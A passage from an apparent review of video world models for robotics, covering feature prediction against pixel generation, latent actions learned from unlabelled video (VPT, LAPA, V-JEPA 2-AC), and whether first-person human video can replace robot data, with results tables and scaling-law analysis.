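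The table gives Physics-IQ scores for several ways of choosing among generated videos. VideoMAE is related to VideoMAEv2, and its error in reconstructing hidden pixels is the measure of surprise here. Qwen3-VL judged whether each video was physically plausible.

| How the system chose the video | MAGI-1, three seconds | MAGI-1, one frame | Sora 2, one frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| No choice | 55.2 | 29.8 | 42.3 |
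| VideoMAE | 54.7 | 30.0 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 54.4 | 30.2 | 42.5 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 60.3 | 36.6 | 46.4 |
| V-JEPA 2 with steering | 62.0 | 36.3 | |

V-JEPA 2 was the only useful judge. Generators evidently produce better physics in some of their attempts than in a typical one, so part of their shortfall comes from which video they output rather than from what they have learned. This is similar to the readout failures of vision-language models, except that the right answer here is only one of many possible outputs.

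People noticed a smaller difference. Five annotators compared MAGI-1 videos made with and without the method, and when they had a preference, they found the version made with it more plausible 54.9% of the time. For videos made from text alone, the figure was 59.3%. An automatic judge rated more of MAGI-1's text-based videos as following physics (33.1%, up from 25.0%) but fewer as matching the prompt (44.8%, down from 54.4%). V-JEPA 2 does not receive the prompt, so it cannot measure whether a video shows what the user asked for. If seeds set physical values, as Khanbayov and Kurban found, the method may also favour Earth's gravity when a user asks for the Moon's.

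V-JEPA 2's surprise does not reliably track physics either, as Hristov and colleagues showed with falling balls. The gains on Physics-IQ are still meaningful, because that score compares the result with real footage and does not depend on V-JEPA 2. Yuan and colleagues say that their judge has learned little about weight and friction. The method also takes a lot of computing time. One MAGI-1 video took 266 seconds on eight processors, so making 16 one after another takes about 71 minutes. Steering multiplies that time by almost five, to nearly six hours, and adds less than two points over choosing among the videos without steering.

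### Generators built on predictable features

In the work by Yuan and colleagues, the generator and the feature model remain separate. Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, combined the two objectives in training. They started from an ordinary autoencoder and added a term that rewards codes whose future is easy to predict:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rebuild}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{predict}}$$

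A small artificial test shows why training needs both a rebuilding term and a prediction term. Each observation contained 102 numbers. Two followed a simple rule, and the other 100 were fresh random noise at every step, unpredictable like the motion of windblown leaves. Codes trained only to rebuild the observation were as hard to predict as the observation itself. Codes trained only for prediction kept the two useful numbers and lost almost everything else. Codes trained with both terms rebuilt the observation nearly as well as those trained only to rebuild it, and the error in predicting the next code was almost 50 times lower.

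Scardecchia and Yang then trained generators on videos of robot arms, with the robots' recorded commands as input. In their cleanest comparison, the autoencoders rebuilt pictures equally well and differed only in the added training objective. On videos from unfamiliar robot setups, the pixel error (in thousandths) was 33.9 with no added objective, 34.2 when the codes had to predict the next frame's pixels, and 29.1 when they had to predict the next frame's codes (latent prediction). This favours latent prediction, and the comparison is better controlled than those between finished models. However, making the autoencoder rebuild pictures equally well took about 35 times as many training updates.

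To reduce this burden, the researchers also give the decoder an earlier frame. The decoder copies the table and the wall from that frame, so the codes need to hold only what has changed. The results table compares this design with ordinary reconstruction after the same number of training updates.

| Measure | Rebuilding only | Latent prediction and earlier frame |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel error, familiar setups (thousandths) | 14.3 | 14.3 |
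| Pixel error, unfamiliar setups | 36.2 | 27.5 |
| Pixel error, end of long videos | 47.9 | 39.1 |
| Agreement with real robot results, 10 noise-removal steps | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Agreement with real robot results, 2 steps | 0.21 | 0.67 |

The last two rows show how closely success rates in the generated world correlate with those on real robots. Three robot control programs attempted 17 tasks in the generated world, and a vision-language model judged from the video whether each attempt succeeded. With ten steps, the difference between the designs is about as large as the uncertainty. With two steps, the difference is large, so the new design gives usable results with a fifth of the computation. These tests measure how closely a generated video matches a real one and don't isolate any physical law.

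Another option is to build a physical principle into the model. Xiao and Ghaffari (2026), in *LaWM*, replaced the free choice of the next state with a rule from classical mechanics, the principle of least action. Their network learns the equivalent of kinetic and potential energy for the compressed picture, and the next state has to satisfy the equation that follows from them. For an object with constant mass and no forces on it, the equation reduces to

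$$q_{k+1} - q_k = q_k - q_{k-1}$$

where $q_k$ is the state at step $k$. The object moves the same distance at every step, as Newton's first law requires. Xiao and Ghaffari report steadier motion over long predictions, both in simulations and in robot videos. They do not claim that the learned states are real positions. In its basic form, the principle also covers only systems without friction or motors, and robot scenes have both.

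### Feature prediction and pixel generation compared

No single test directly measures the physics of both kinds of model, because Physics-IQ requires a finished video, which V-JEPA does not make. On the surprise tests, V-JEPA 2 had only a small lead over Cosmos. The evidence for feature prediction is stronger where researchers compared both objectives on the same task. As a judge, V-JEPA 2 picked better videos than VideoMAE did, and predicting codes improved the robot generator while predicting pixels barely helped. The two judges also differed in size and training data, so the robot experiment is better evidence, although it covers only one kind of scene. Neither result shows that a model has learned physical laws that hold outside its training range, and *World Models* (2026), a survey, treats it as an open question whether passively recorded video can teach them.

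Models trained to generate pixels keep more detail than models trained only by prediction. Scardecchia and Yang cite studies in which researchers trained decoders to rebuild pictures from prediction-only models. The pictures had lost background textures and, in long predictions from LeWorldModel, the direction in which the robot's gripper pointed. A robot needs that direction to insert a key. Rebuilding pixels forces a model to keep such details, but also details irrelevant to the task, such as wallpaper.

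Feature prediction takes less computation than video generation because the predictor works on compact features and doesn't generate frames. A diffusion generator repeats its calculation at every noise-removal step and then decodes the result. The difference matters most when a robot compares hundreds of possible movements before making one.

Video generators are more useful than models that predict features when an engineer or a vision-language model has to judge the outcome. Either can judge a generated video of a robot folding a cloth, but not a list of predicted features. Some robotics groups also use generators as the starting point for models that control robots. All these uses require the model to predict what a particular movement will do, but most video does not record the commands that produced the movements it shows.

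## Learning to act from video that has no action labels

To predict what a movement will do, a robot needs the distribution

$$p(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t)$$

where $o_t$ is the current frame, $a_t$ the command and $o_{t+1}$ the next frame. Action-free video contains no commands, so a model trained on it can learn only $p(o_{t+1} \mid o_t)$, which describes how scenes usually continue. Oh describes this as the difference between seeing and doing, two levels in a hierarchy of causal reasoning that the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed.

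Researchers want to use such video anyway because recordings with commands are scarce. Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues (2026) note in *HubEgo-100K* that 50 people took 12 months to collect DROID, a public dataset with 350 hours of teleoperation. One public collection of first-person video has more than 100,000 hours.

### Why watching does not reveal what an action does

The two distributions are related by

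$$p(o_{t+1} \mid o_t) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid o_t)\, p(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a)$$

where $\pi(a \mid o_t)$ is how often the person in the video takes action $a$. Video determines the left side, but many combinations of habits and effects on the right side give the same total.

Suppose a toy car has a remote control with two buttons, A and B, and the video shows the car but not the remote. At each step someone presses one button, without regard to earlier presses. The table describes two cars that work differently.

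| | Car 1 | Car 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How often the person presses A | 60% | 50% |
| Chance that the car moves after A | 100% | 80% |
| Chance that the car moves after B | 0% | 40% |
| Share of steps in which the car moves | 60% | 60% |

Car 1 moves 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 of the time, and Car 2 moves 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 of the time. The videos have identical statistics, so a million more hours would only measure the 60% more precisely. Someone who wants the car to stay still needs to know which car it is, because pressing B always works for Car 1 but fails 40% of the time for Car 2.

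Showing more of the scene helps but does not remove the problem. *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* (2026) compares the problem to the function $f(u) = u^2$, where an output of 1 could have come from 1 or −1. Different physical changes can look the same, such as a plain white ball spinning one way or the other. The same physical change can also have different causes. For example, a door may move because someone pushed it or because of a draught. Forces, such as the strength of a hand's grip, are often invisible too.

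Video of people with different habits offers a partial solution. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, actions and their effects can be recovered if the demonstrators vary enough. Intuitively, a person who pressed only A would show A's effect by itself. The recovered actions have no names, so a robot would still need some recordings with commands to learn which of its motors produces which effect.

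### Inverse dynamics and Video PreTraining

A model can learn from a small set of labelled recordings to infer each action from the frames around it, a task called inverse dynamics. It can then label the rest of the video. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI used this method in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) to train a model to play Minecraft.

The researchers paid contractors to play while software recorded their keys and mouse, producing 1,962 hours of labelled play. A network trained on these recordings predicted key presses with 90.6% accuracy and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement. They then collected 270,000 hours of online video, filtered it to about 70,000 hours, and used the network to label it with predicted actions. They trained a second model to predict those actions from past frames alone, as a player has to.

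Labelling an action is easier than predicting it because the labelling network also receives later frames. If a menu is closed in one frame and open in the next, the player almost certainly pressed the key that opens it. Predicting that key press in advance requires guessing what the player wants. Baker and colleagues found that the inverse model needed about a hundredth as much data as a model trained to imitate players directly. In a test on a smaller set of videos, about 100 labelled hours gave nearly the full benefit. They estimated the cost of enough contractor data at about $2,000, whereas recording contractors on the scale of the online collection would have cost millions.

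The model trained on video made 0.19 crafting tables, an early step in the game, per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. Further training on contractors' house-building sessions raised the model's rate 213-fold. The researchers also further trained a smaller version on videos of early play, then used reinforcement learning with rewards for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. It made the diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games, compared with 12% for people, and an iron pickaxe in more than 80%, compared with 57% for people. A model that started reinforcement learning from random weights earned almost no reward, so the pretrained model had learned skills from video that trial and error alone did not find.

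The reinforcement learning took about 1.3 million games, or roughly 200,000 hours of play in which the model's actions were known, more than the whole filtered video collection. Software can run many copies of a game at once, but one robot arm working day and night would need over 20 years to log as many hours.

Minecraft also suits the method because each key has the same effect in every player's copy. Robots differ from one another and from people, so an inverse model trained on one robot may mislabel video of another.

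### Latent actions: Genie and LAPA

With latent actions, training needs no action labels until its last stage. A latent action is a code, learned without labels, for what changed between two video frames. In *Latent Action Pretraining from Videos*, Ye, Jang and colleagues (2024) used such codes to train LAPA, a vision-language-action model. They learned the codes with a network adapted from Genie (Bruce and colleagues, 2024), which lets users steer a generated scene by mapping their inputs to latent actions.

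In LAPA, an encoder receives two video frames and outputs a code. A decoder receives only the earlier frame and the code, and has to rebuild the later frame. The code has four symbols with eight possible values each, giving only $8^4 = 4{,}096$ codes. That is far too few to describe a picture, so the code has to capture what changed between the frames. For example, the code 1-1-3-2 made the decoder draw the arm moving down and to the left, even for different robots in different rooms.

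The encoder then assigns codes to all the video, and a vision-language model learns to predict the code from the current frame and a written instruction. Robots cannot execute these codes, so Ye and colleagues then replace the model's output layer and fine-tune the model on robot recordings that include commands.

They tested this on a real arm with three tasks: putting an object in a sink, covering one with a towel and knocking one over. Every model received the same 150 labelled recordings per task. Each model then made 54 attempts, with partial credit for partial success. OpenVLA was pretrained on robot commands. ActionVLA uses the same vision-language model as LAPA but was pretrained on commands instead of codes. Bridge contains recordings from a different type of arm, while Open X-Embodiment pools recordings from many robots.

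| Model | Pretraining data | Commands used in pretraining | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot pretraining | none | no | 21.2% |
| OpenVLA | Bridge | yes | 30.8% |
| ActionVLA | Bridge | yes | 32.6% |
| LAPA | Bridge | no | 36.8% |
| LAPA | 220,000 clips of people handling objects | no | 34.0% |
| OpenVLA | Open X-Embodiment | yes | 43.9% |
| LAPA | Open X-Embodiment | no | 50.1% |

LAPA, which was pretrained without the robot's commands, did better than the models pretrained with them. Ye and colleagues suspect that the models pretrained on Bridge commands had adapted too closely to that arm. LAPA and OpenVLA differ on Open X-Embodiment by only about three attempts out of 54, and they also started from different vision-language models. The result with human clips is more surprising, because a person's body differs more from the test robot than the Bridge arm does, yet the model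 still matched those pretrained on Bridge commands.

LAPA was better than OpenVLA at reaching for objects (83% against 67%) but worse at putting them in the sink, mostly because it closed the gripper too early. Each recording contains only one or two grasps, so 150 recordings give it few examples of grasping to learn from.

In simulation, pretraining on real commands worked clearly better than pretraining on inferred ones. On a block-pushing task where pretraining and fine-tuning used the same simulated robot, ActionVLA, which uses the real commands, succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 62% for LAPA and 44% for an inverse-dynamics method modelled on VPT. When the pretraining recordings came from real robots instead, the success rates fell to 65%, 34% and 18%. The model succeeded 16% of the time without pretraining. The inverse-dynamics model was trained on a small labelled set from the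 simulation, and it helped very little with video from elsewhere.

The codes also record changes that the person or robot did not cause. In human videos, Ye and colleagues found that some codes represented camera movements. This is the same identifiability problem, because the training objective rewards a code for predicting the next frame, whatever caused the change.

### How far latent actions have come since LAPA

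*Latent Action Pretraining Through World Modeling* (2025) aims at models small enough for practical use. It reports that pretraining on latent actions works better than pretraining on real robot commands, both in simulation and on a real robot, though its models, too, are fine-tuned on commands afterwards.

In *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning*, Bu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 41 latent action designs under the same conditions. One of the simplest, an inverse model and a forward model trained together on raw frames, did best on average across three simulated benchmarks. Adding optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves, made it perform worse.

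They also tested how much real commands help while the vision-language model is learning from video, before the final training on robot recordings. Models succeeded about 71% of the time whether they learned only latent actions at that stage or both latent actions and real commands. The best way of using the commands raised this to 72.1%. Latent actions can therefore replace most of the labels at that stage, although the final stage still used recordings with commands.

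Bu and colleagues compared two models on a real robot arm, one that had learned latent actions and one that had not. They tested both on four tasks at five points during the final stage of training. The model with latent actions succeeded in 317 of 400 attempts, and the other in 259. It also learned faster, reaching 85% success after 10,000 training steps, while the other reached 76% after 40,000.

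Researchers often judge latent actions by how accurately a small trained probe can recover real commands from them. In these tests, how well the latent actions helped rebuild the next frame was usually a better guide to success on the robot task, but neither measure was reliable for picking the best model.

Researchers have not settled whether the codes should come from a fixed list, as in LAPA, or vary continuously. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation for why fixed lists work well. In tests by Bu and colleagues, a fixed list did best when the robot started from unfamiliar positions (51.7%, against 43% to 47% for continuous codes). *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) found continuous codes better suited to the complicated actions in natural video.

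### V-JEPA 2-AC: learn from video first, add actions later

Another approach learns from video without guessing the actions in it. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) pretrained a video encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by latent prediction. They then froze the encoder and trained a new action-conditioned predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot recordings from DROID.

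Assran and colleagues call the robot recordings "unlabeled" because they ignored any information about the task or whether the attempt succeeded, but the recordings do contain actions. For every frame, DROID stores seven numbers for the gripper: three for its position, three for its orientation and one for how far it is open. The researchers defined an action as the change in these numbers from one frame to the next, at four frames per second.

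The predictor receives the features of the current and earlier frames, the gripper's state and the action, and predicts the features of the next frame. It is also trained to predict two steps ahead from its own output, to limit the build-up of errors. The model thus learns the distribution that a robot needs, but in the space of learned features.

To carry out a task, the system searches for the action whose predicted result looks most like a picture of the goal. It minimises

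$$E(a_{1:T}) = \lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1$$

Here $a_{1:T}$ is a sequence of $T$ actions, $P$ the predictor, $s_k$ the state of the gripper, $z_k$ the features of the current camera image and $z_g$ those of the goal picture. Each round of planning has four steps:

1. The planner draws random candidate actions from a bell curve, 800 in the reported timing test.
2. The predictor estimates the features that would follow each candidate, and the planner keeps the candidates closest to the goal.
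3. The planner centres a new bell curve on those candidates and draws again, ten times in all.
4. The robot carries out the first action, moving the gripper by at most about 13 cm, and the camera takes a new picture.

The method can plan several actions ahead, but in that timing test it planned only one. One action can be enough, as in a simple reaching example where the correct movement was 10 cm in one direction and $E$ was lowest at about 5 cm in the same direction. The robot would have stopped halfway, then corrected itself using the next picture.

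### What V-JEPA 2-AC could and could not do

Assran and colleagues tested the system on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in DROID, and collected no training data there. They compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action model pretrained on more than a million robot recordings and then fine-tuned on all of DROID. Each percentage below is based on 20 attempts, ten in each laboratory.

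| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

V-JEPA 2-AC did much better at handling objects, but it failed to grasp the box in 15 of 20 attempts. The easiest way to grasp the cup is to put one finger inside the rim, and a slightly inaccurate movement misses the rim. The box allows more grips but requires the gripper to open wide enough. The robot succeeded more often at pick-and-place than at grasping alone, even though pick-and-place includes a grasp. This may be because the robot received three goal pictures for pick-and-place (the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place) and only one for grasping. With 20 attempts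 per task, chance could also explain part of the difference.

The goal pictures make the task much easier because they divide it into stages in advance. Without them, the planner would have to look many steps ahead. Prediction errors accumulate over those steps, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. Assran and colleagues list this difficulty with long-range planning as a limitation, along with the need to give goals as pictures rather than words.

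The predictor was also sensitive to the camera's position. It has to work out from the picture which direction is "forward" for the arm, and the picture may not show this when the robot's base is out of view. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked for all their experiments. This is a small version of the toy car problem, since the same command could have several different effects consistent with one view.

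In one laboratory, the researchers also compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, a video generator pretrained on 20 million hours of video and then trained on DROID with actions. Cosmos reached the target position in 80% of attempts but never completed a pick-and-place task. It took four minutes to choose each action with 80 candidates per round, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds with 800. At 18 actions per pick-and-place attempt, Cosmos needed 72 minutes of planning and V-JEPA 2-AC about five. The smaller search may explain some of Cosmos's poor result, but a larger one would have taken even longer.

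These comparisons do not show how much the million hours of video contributed, because Octo and Cosmos differ from V-JEPA 2-AC in much more than pretraining. The simulated-arm test by Alrasheed and colleagues is better controlled, but it compared encoders rather than amounts of video.

Two follow-ups from 2026 build on these ideas. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* trains its world model only on natural video, using latent actions in place of robot recordings. A small controller then translates known robot actions into latent ones, so the world model can solve manipulation tasks. The learned actions describe movement relative to the camera, because the people, animals and objects in natural video do not share a common body. *V-JEPA Policy* uses predictive video features as the basis for world-action models, which predict future video and robot actions together.

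### How much labelled interaction each method needed

The table compares the data behind the main results. For VPT, the last column counts the play during reinforcement learning.

| Method | Action-free video | Recordings with actions | Trial and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | about 70,000 hours | 1,962 hours (about 100 may be enough) | about 200,000 hours |
| LAPA | robot videos with commands left out, or 220,000 human clips | 150 per task, 450 in all | none |
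| V-JEPA 2-AC | over a million hours | under 62 hours, about 23,000 recordings | none |

The amounts are not directly comparable because LAPA's 450 recordings came from the arm and the three kinds of task used in its test, while V-JEPA 2-AC's 62 hours covered many tasks and included no recordings from the test laboratories. Both results apply to one type of arm on a table. Gao, Gautam and colleagues likewise observe in *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, that features learned from human video still need robot data or some other link to the robot's actions.

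The need for labelled actions supports the strong form of the action explanation only for control. Nobody can tell from video alone what an unseen button does, so a learner has to press it or have a record of someone pressing it. A picture of crossing lines, however, already determines the route of each line, so the identifiability argument gives no reason to think that a model needs a body to trace one.

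## HumanScale: first-person human video against robot data

Each method that learned control from video still needed some robot recordings paired with the robot's commands. Such recordings are scarce, so robotics groups want to know how much of the training data can come from people instead. Egocentric video is the closest substitute, because a camera on a person's head films hands and objects from roughly where a robot's head camera would be.

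Ma, Bi and colleagues (June 2026) made the most direct comparison of human video and robot data in *HumanScale*. They pretrained one copy of a model on 5,000 hours of human video and another on 5,000 hours of robot recordings, then trained both on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations. They concluded that human video prepared the model better, especially for tasks missing from the demonstrations.

### The supply of robot and human data

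The table gives some of the public datasets that *HumanScale* lists.

| Dataset | Hours | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DROID (robot) | 350 | 50 people steering robots over 12 months |
| AgiBot World (robot) | 2,976 | a fleet of 100 robots |
| All public robot data, pooled | about 20,000 | many laboratories |
| Ego4D (human) | 3,670 | 931 people in daily life |
| Egocentric-100K (human) | 100,405 | 14,228 workers, mostly in factories |
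| HumanNet (human) | 1,000,000 | mostly web video, over 800,000 hours of it first-person |

At DROID's pace, the same 50 people would need about 14 years to record 5,000 hours. Every hour of teleoperation takes an hour of a trained operator's time, plus a robot, a steering rig, a staged scene and maintenance. ALOHA, a two-armed design considered cheap, costs about $20,000 per station. *HumanScale* gives no cost per hour for either kind of data. It argues that the cost of robot data rises in proportion to the hours recorded, while people can wear a camera during work they are already doing, and web video costs nothing to film.

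The total for human video shrinks once researchers keep only what a robot could learn from. In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept about 1,850 of about 18,000 hours of raw video. In *Open-HumanWAM*, a November follow-up by much of the HumanScale team, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) kept 50,000 of 104,000 hours, dropping clips in which the hands were out of view, the tracking jumped or hardly anything moved. This filtering takes computation, but software does most of it.

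Human video also comes from many more places than robot data. The first version of Amirian and colleagues' HubEgo-100K has about 10,000 hours of video, which 12,227 people filmed in some 15,500 workplaces and homes. DROID's 350 hours of robot data come from 564 scenes.

### How hand movements become robot actions

The embodiment gap is the difference in body, reach and sensors between the source of the data and the robot that learns from it. To bridge this gap, *HumanScale* adds pseudo-action labels to its human video. Software estimates the pose of each hand in every frame, and the wrist's position and orientation stand in for those of a robot's gripper.

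*Open-HumanWAM* describes how its pipeline also turns the distance $d$ between thumb and index fingertip into a gripper opening $g$:

$$g = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{d - d_0}{d_1 - d_0}\right)\right)$$

Here $d_0$ is the typical fingertip distance for a closed hand and $d_1$ for an open one, and the minimum and maximum keep the result between 0 and 1. If those distances are 2 cm and 10 cm, fingertips 5 cm apart give an opening of 0.375.

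The same reach can produce different numbers in different datasets, because one measures positions from the camera and another from a fixed point in the room, with axes that point different ways. The follow-up team measured the effect on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark in which a two-armed robot does 50 tasks at a table. The team trained each model on 50 demonstrations per task in a plain scene, then tested it in that scene, with new backgrounds and table textures, and in a fully varied scene that also changed the lighting, clutter and table height. After pretraining on the same 1,000 hours of human video, a model given data with consistent axes succeeded in 52.2% of attempts with new backgrounds, compared with 43.2% for a model given the original numbers.

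The sensor gap is harder to close. Many robots have wrist cameras, but most people who film their work wear only a head camera. In one version of the *Open-HumanWAM* model, adding wrist cameras during robot training cut the success rate with new backgrounds from 46.1% to about 34%, but barely changed it in the plain scene. The loss was much smaller in a version whose action predictions could use predicted future video.

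### What HumanScale tested

*HumanScale* uses a world-action model whose video part started from Wan 2.2, an open video generator trained on general video. The researchers chose the 5,000 hours of human video for variety in objects, skills and surroundings. They pooled the robot data from several robots and made sure none of its tasks appeared in later training or tests.

Both copies then trained on 100 demonstrations of each of 15 tasks from AgiBot World. The researchers compared their errors in predicting a robot's recorded actions. The "seen" recordings show the same 15 tasks with unfamiliar objects, and the "unseen" ones show 25 other tasks.

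A separate test ran the models on a real two-armed robot, which had to put a cup on a coaster, sort fruit and vegetables, and stamp. The table combines both tests. The errors in the first row are calculated from the reported percentage improvements.

| Pretraining after Wan 2.2 | Error, seen tasks | Error, unseen tasks | Real robot, familiar objects | Real robot, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
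| None | about 0.0103 | about 0.0268 | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| 5,000 hours of robot data | 0.0071 | 0.0254 | not run | not run |
| 5,000 hours of human video | 0.0067 | 0.0204 | 92.5% | 90.0% |

The paper's abstract reports that human video led to a 24% lower error and to success rates 52.5% and 90% higher (both differences in percentage points), "with the same amount of pretraining data". All three figures compare human pretraining with no such pretraining, though a reader could easily take them as gains over robot data. The human-pretrained copy's error was about 20% lower than the robot-pretrained copy's on unseen tasks and 6% lower on seen ones. The 90% success rate on a real robot shows that 5,000 hours of human video helped a lot, but nobody ran the robot-pretrained copy on a real robot, so it's unknown whether 5,000 hours of robot data would have helped as much.

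On unseen tasks, the error stayed near 0.025 at every robot dataset size from 100 to 5,000 hours, but it fell from 0.0234 to 0.0204 with more human video.

### What a logarithmic law implies for each tenfold increase

The errors with human video roughly follow a logarithmic law, in which $D$ is the number of hours and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results:

$$L(D) = a - b\ln D, \qquad L(10D) - L(D) = -b\ln 10 \approx -2.3\,b$$

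Each tenfold increase in data therefore lowers the error by the same amount. The figures at 100 and 5,000 hours imply a drop of about 0.0018 per tenfold increase on unseen tasks. If the law held, 50,000 hours would bring the error to about 0.0186 and 500,000 hours to about 0.0169. The second drop would take 450,000 extra hours, compared with 45,000 for the first. Training on all of HumanNet's million hours would lower the error by about a fifth from its level at 5,000 hours.

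Under such a law, how much a developer can improve a model depends on the price of an hour of data. If an hour of robot data always costs the same, each equal improvement costs ten times as much as the last. Human video allows perhaps two or three more tenfold increases in data before the supply runs out.

Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, had reported a similar law in February. They pretrained a vision-language-action model on up to 20,854 hours of human video with estimated hand movements, and fitted

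$$L = 0.024 - 0.003\ln D$$

The fit is almost perfect, but the formula as printed cannot be right if $D$ is in hours, as they state. The error would reach zero at about 3,000 hours and then become negative, which an average squared error cannot be. If $D$ counts thousands of hours, the error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, which is probably what they meant. The law describes how well the model predicts hand movements in other human videos, which is easier to improve than robot control. To see how the two are related, Zheng and colleagues trained each model further on robot demonstrations of five difficult tasks, such as separating one card from a deck. The average task-completion score, which gives partial credit, rose from 0.30 after 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 after 20,000.

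*Open-HumanWAM* fits the law to success rates in simulation. With new backgrounds, the fitted gain is 15.9 percentage points per tenfold increase in human video, and the model reached 58.1% at 10,000 hours. Three more tenfold increases at that rate would give 106%, so the gains must eventually shrink. A stronger version of the model went from 62.4% at 5,000 hours to 73.2% at 50,000, a gain of 10.8 points. In the plain scene, more human video didn't help that version, which succeeded 87% to 89% of the time with any amount of it and 87.9% of the time with none.

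The longest series comes from Dyna Robotics, which announced its DYNA-2 model in August 2026. The company's press release describes the result as the "first true scaling law in robotics", though EgoScale's came six months earlier. According to the newsletter post *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, the company pretrained the model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours of video. After further training on robot data, average success on 14 tasks was 20%, 28%, 45% and 53%. On one of the tasks, turning a key in a lockbox, success jumped from 0% at every size up to 100,000 hours to 90% at a million. A smooth scaling law for the average is therefore little help in predicting when a particular skill will appear. These are the company's own figures.

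### Whether the advantage comes from variety or from the human body

HumanScale's human and robot pretraining sets also differed in variety and in the number of actions per hour. The human video covered a far wider range of places, objects and activities, because the researchers selected it for variety and most robot recordings come from a few laboratories. In the 100-hour sets, the human video had about 45,000 separate action sequences, more than five times the robot data's total of about 8,000, because teleoperated arms move slowly and often stand idle.

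*Open-HumanWAM* offers some evidence on how much variety matters when the body stays the same. The team built two series of human video datasets, both ending in the same 5,000-hour collection. In one, the 100-hour set covered 62 tasks in 222 scenes, and larger sets covered more. In the other, every set covered all 2,288 tasks and 2,953 scenes. Success rose faster in the series that broadened as it grew, gaining an extra 4.7 points per tenfold increase in hours when tested with new backgrounds. The team concludes that developers should increase variety along with hours. Because both series end with the same data, the steeper line also means that 100 narrow hours did worse than 100 varied hours, by about eight points on the fitted lines.

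Other robotics research supports this. Amirian and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues, who found that robots generalise better as the number of training environments and objects grows, while extra demonstrations in the same place soon stop helping. Variety probably explains much of HumanScale's result. To separate its effect from that of embodiment, researchers would need human video and robot data that are equally varied. Nobody has robot data as varied as the human video, but it would be easy to select human video as narrow as the robot data.

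The follow-up repeated the comparison using success rates instead of prediction errors. It pretrained models on either human data or the same duration of robot data, gave them all the same robot training, and then tested them in RoboTwin.

| Pretraining data | New backgrounds | Fully varied scene |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours of human video | 48.2% | 25.9% |
| 5,000 hours of human video | 52.3% | 27.6% |
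| 5,000 hours of robot data | 45.6% | 22.4% |

Human video did better than robot data at 500 hours and above, and 1,000 hours of it did better than 5,000 hours of robot data. But at 100 hours, where the human set was narrowest, robot data did slightly better in both kinds of changed scene.

The results also qualify HumanScale's finding that gains from robot data stall. On RoboTwin with new backgrounds, the robot-pretrained model was slightly above the human-pretrained model's 25.2% at 100 hours and reached 45.6% at 5,000, so additional robot data clearly helped. RoboTwin tests generalisation to new scenery with the same tasks, while HumanScale's unseen recordings test generalisation to new tasks. Robot data from a few laboratories may teach a model to handle new backgrounds without teaching it new skills.

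Like the original, the follow-up did not test a robot-pretrained model on real robots. Its human-pretrained model succeeded in 27 of 40 attempts after the researchers changed the tablecloth, the lighting or both, while the model without human pretraining succeeded once.

### What the video adds without the labels

Both of HumanScale's copies started from Wan 2.2, so the experiment also tests what general video teaches a robot. Wan 2.2 can produce convincing clips of people handling things, but general video was evidently not enough, because the model never succeeded with new objects when its only further training was the 1,500 demonstrations. The gain from 5,000 more hours of first-person video could have come from the footage itself or from the hand-movement labels attached to it.

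*Open-HumanWAM* separates these two by pretraining one model with the labels and another without them on the same 1,000 hours. The first had labels for about half of the footage and learned to predict both the future video and the hand movements. The second learned to predict only the video. The table shows how often each succeeded after equally long pretraining and training on the same robot demonstrations.

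| Pretraining objective | Plain scene | New backgrounds | Fully varied scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future video only | 70.4% | 13.0% | 3.6% |
| Future video and hand movements | 75.2% | 34.8% | 16.3% |

Longer pretraining hardly changed the video-only model's results, while the model that also received estimated movements kept improving. Most of the benefit outside the plain scene therefore depended on those estimates, as one would expect if passive video cannot show which command causes which change. So HumanScale's result does not support learning control by watching alone. Although the learner never moved anything during pretraining, it received an estimate of how someone else did.

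### Fingers, weaker generators and small gains

HumanScale's labels describe where the wrist goes and how far the hand opens. *EgoStudy* suggests that these coarse movements transfer most easily. The researchers held the robot data fixed at about 350 hours, a quarter of all training samples, and varied the human data from 1% to 100% of their 1,850 hours. They did this for a vision-language-action model and a world-action model, both of which predicted the poses of the wrists and every fingertip.

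More human data lowered the error in predicting how far the wrist moves, by 10% to 20% depending on the model and the robot. It did not consistently improve predictions of how the wrist turns or where the fingertips go. Yuan, Guo and colleagues suggest that errors in the estimated labels obscure small movements, and that fingers of a different shape need different adjustments to keep hold of an object.

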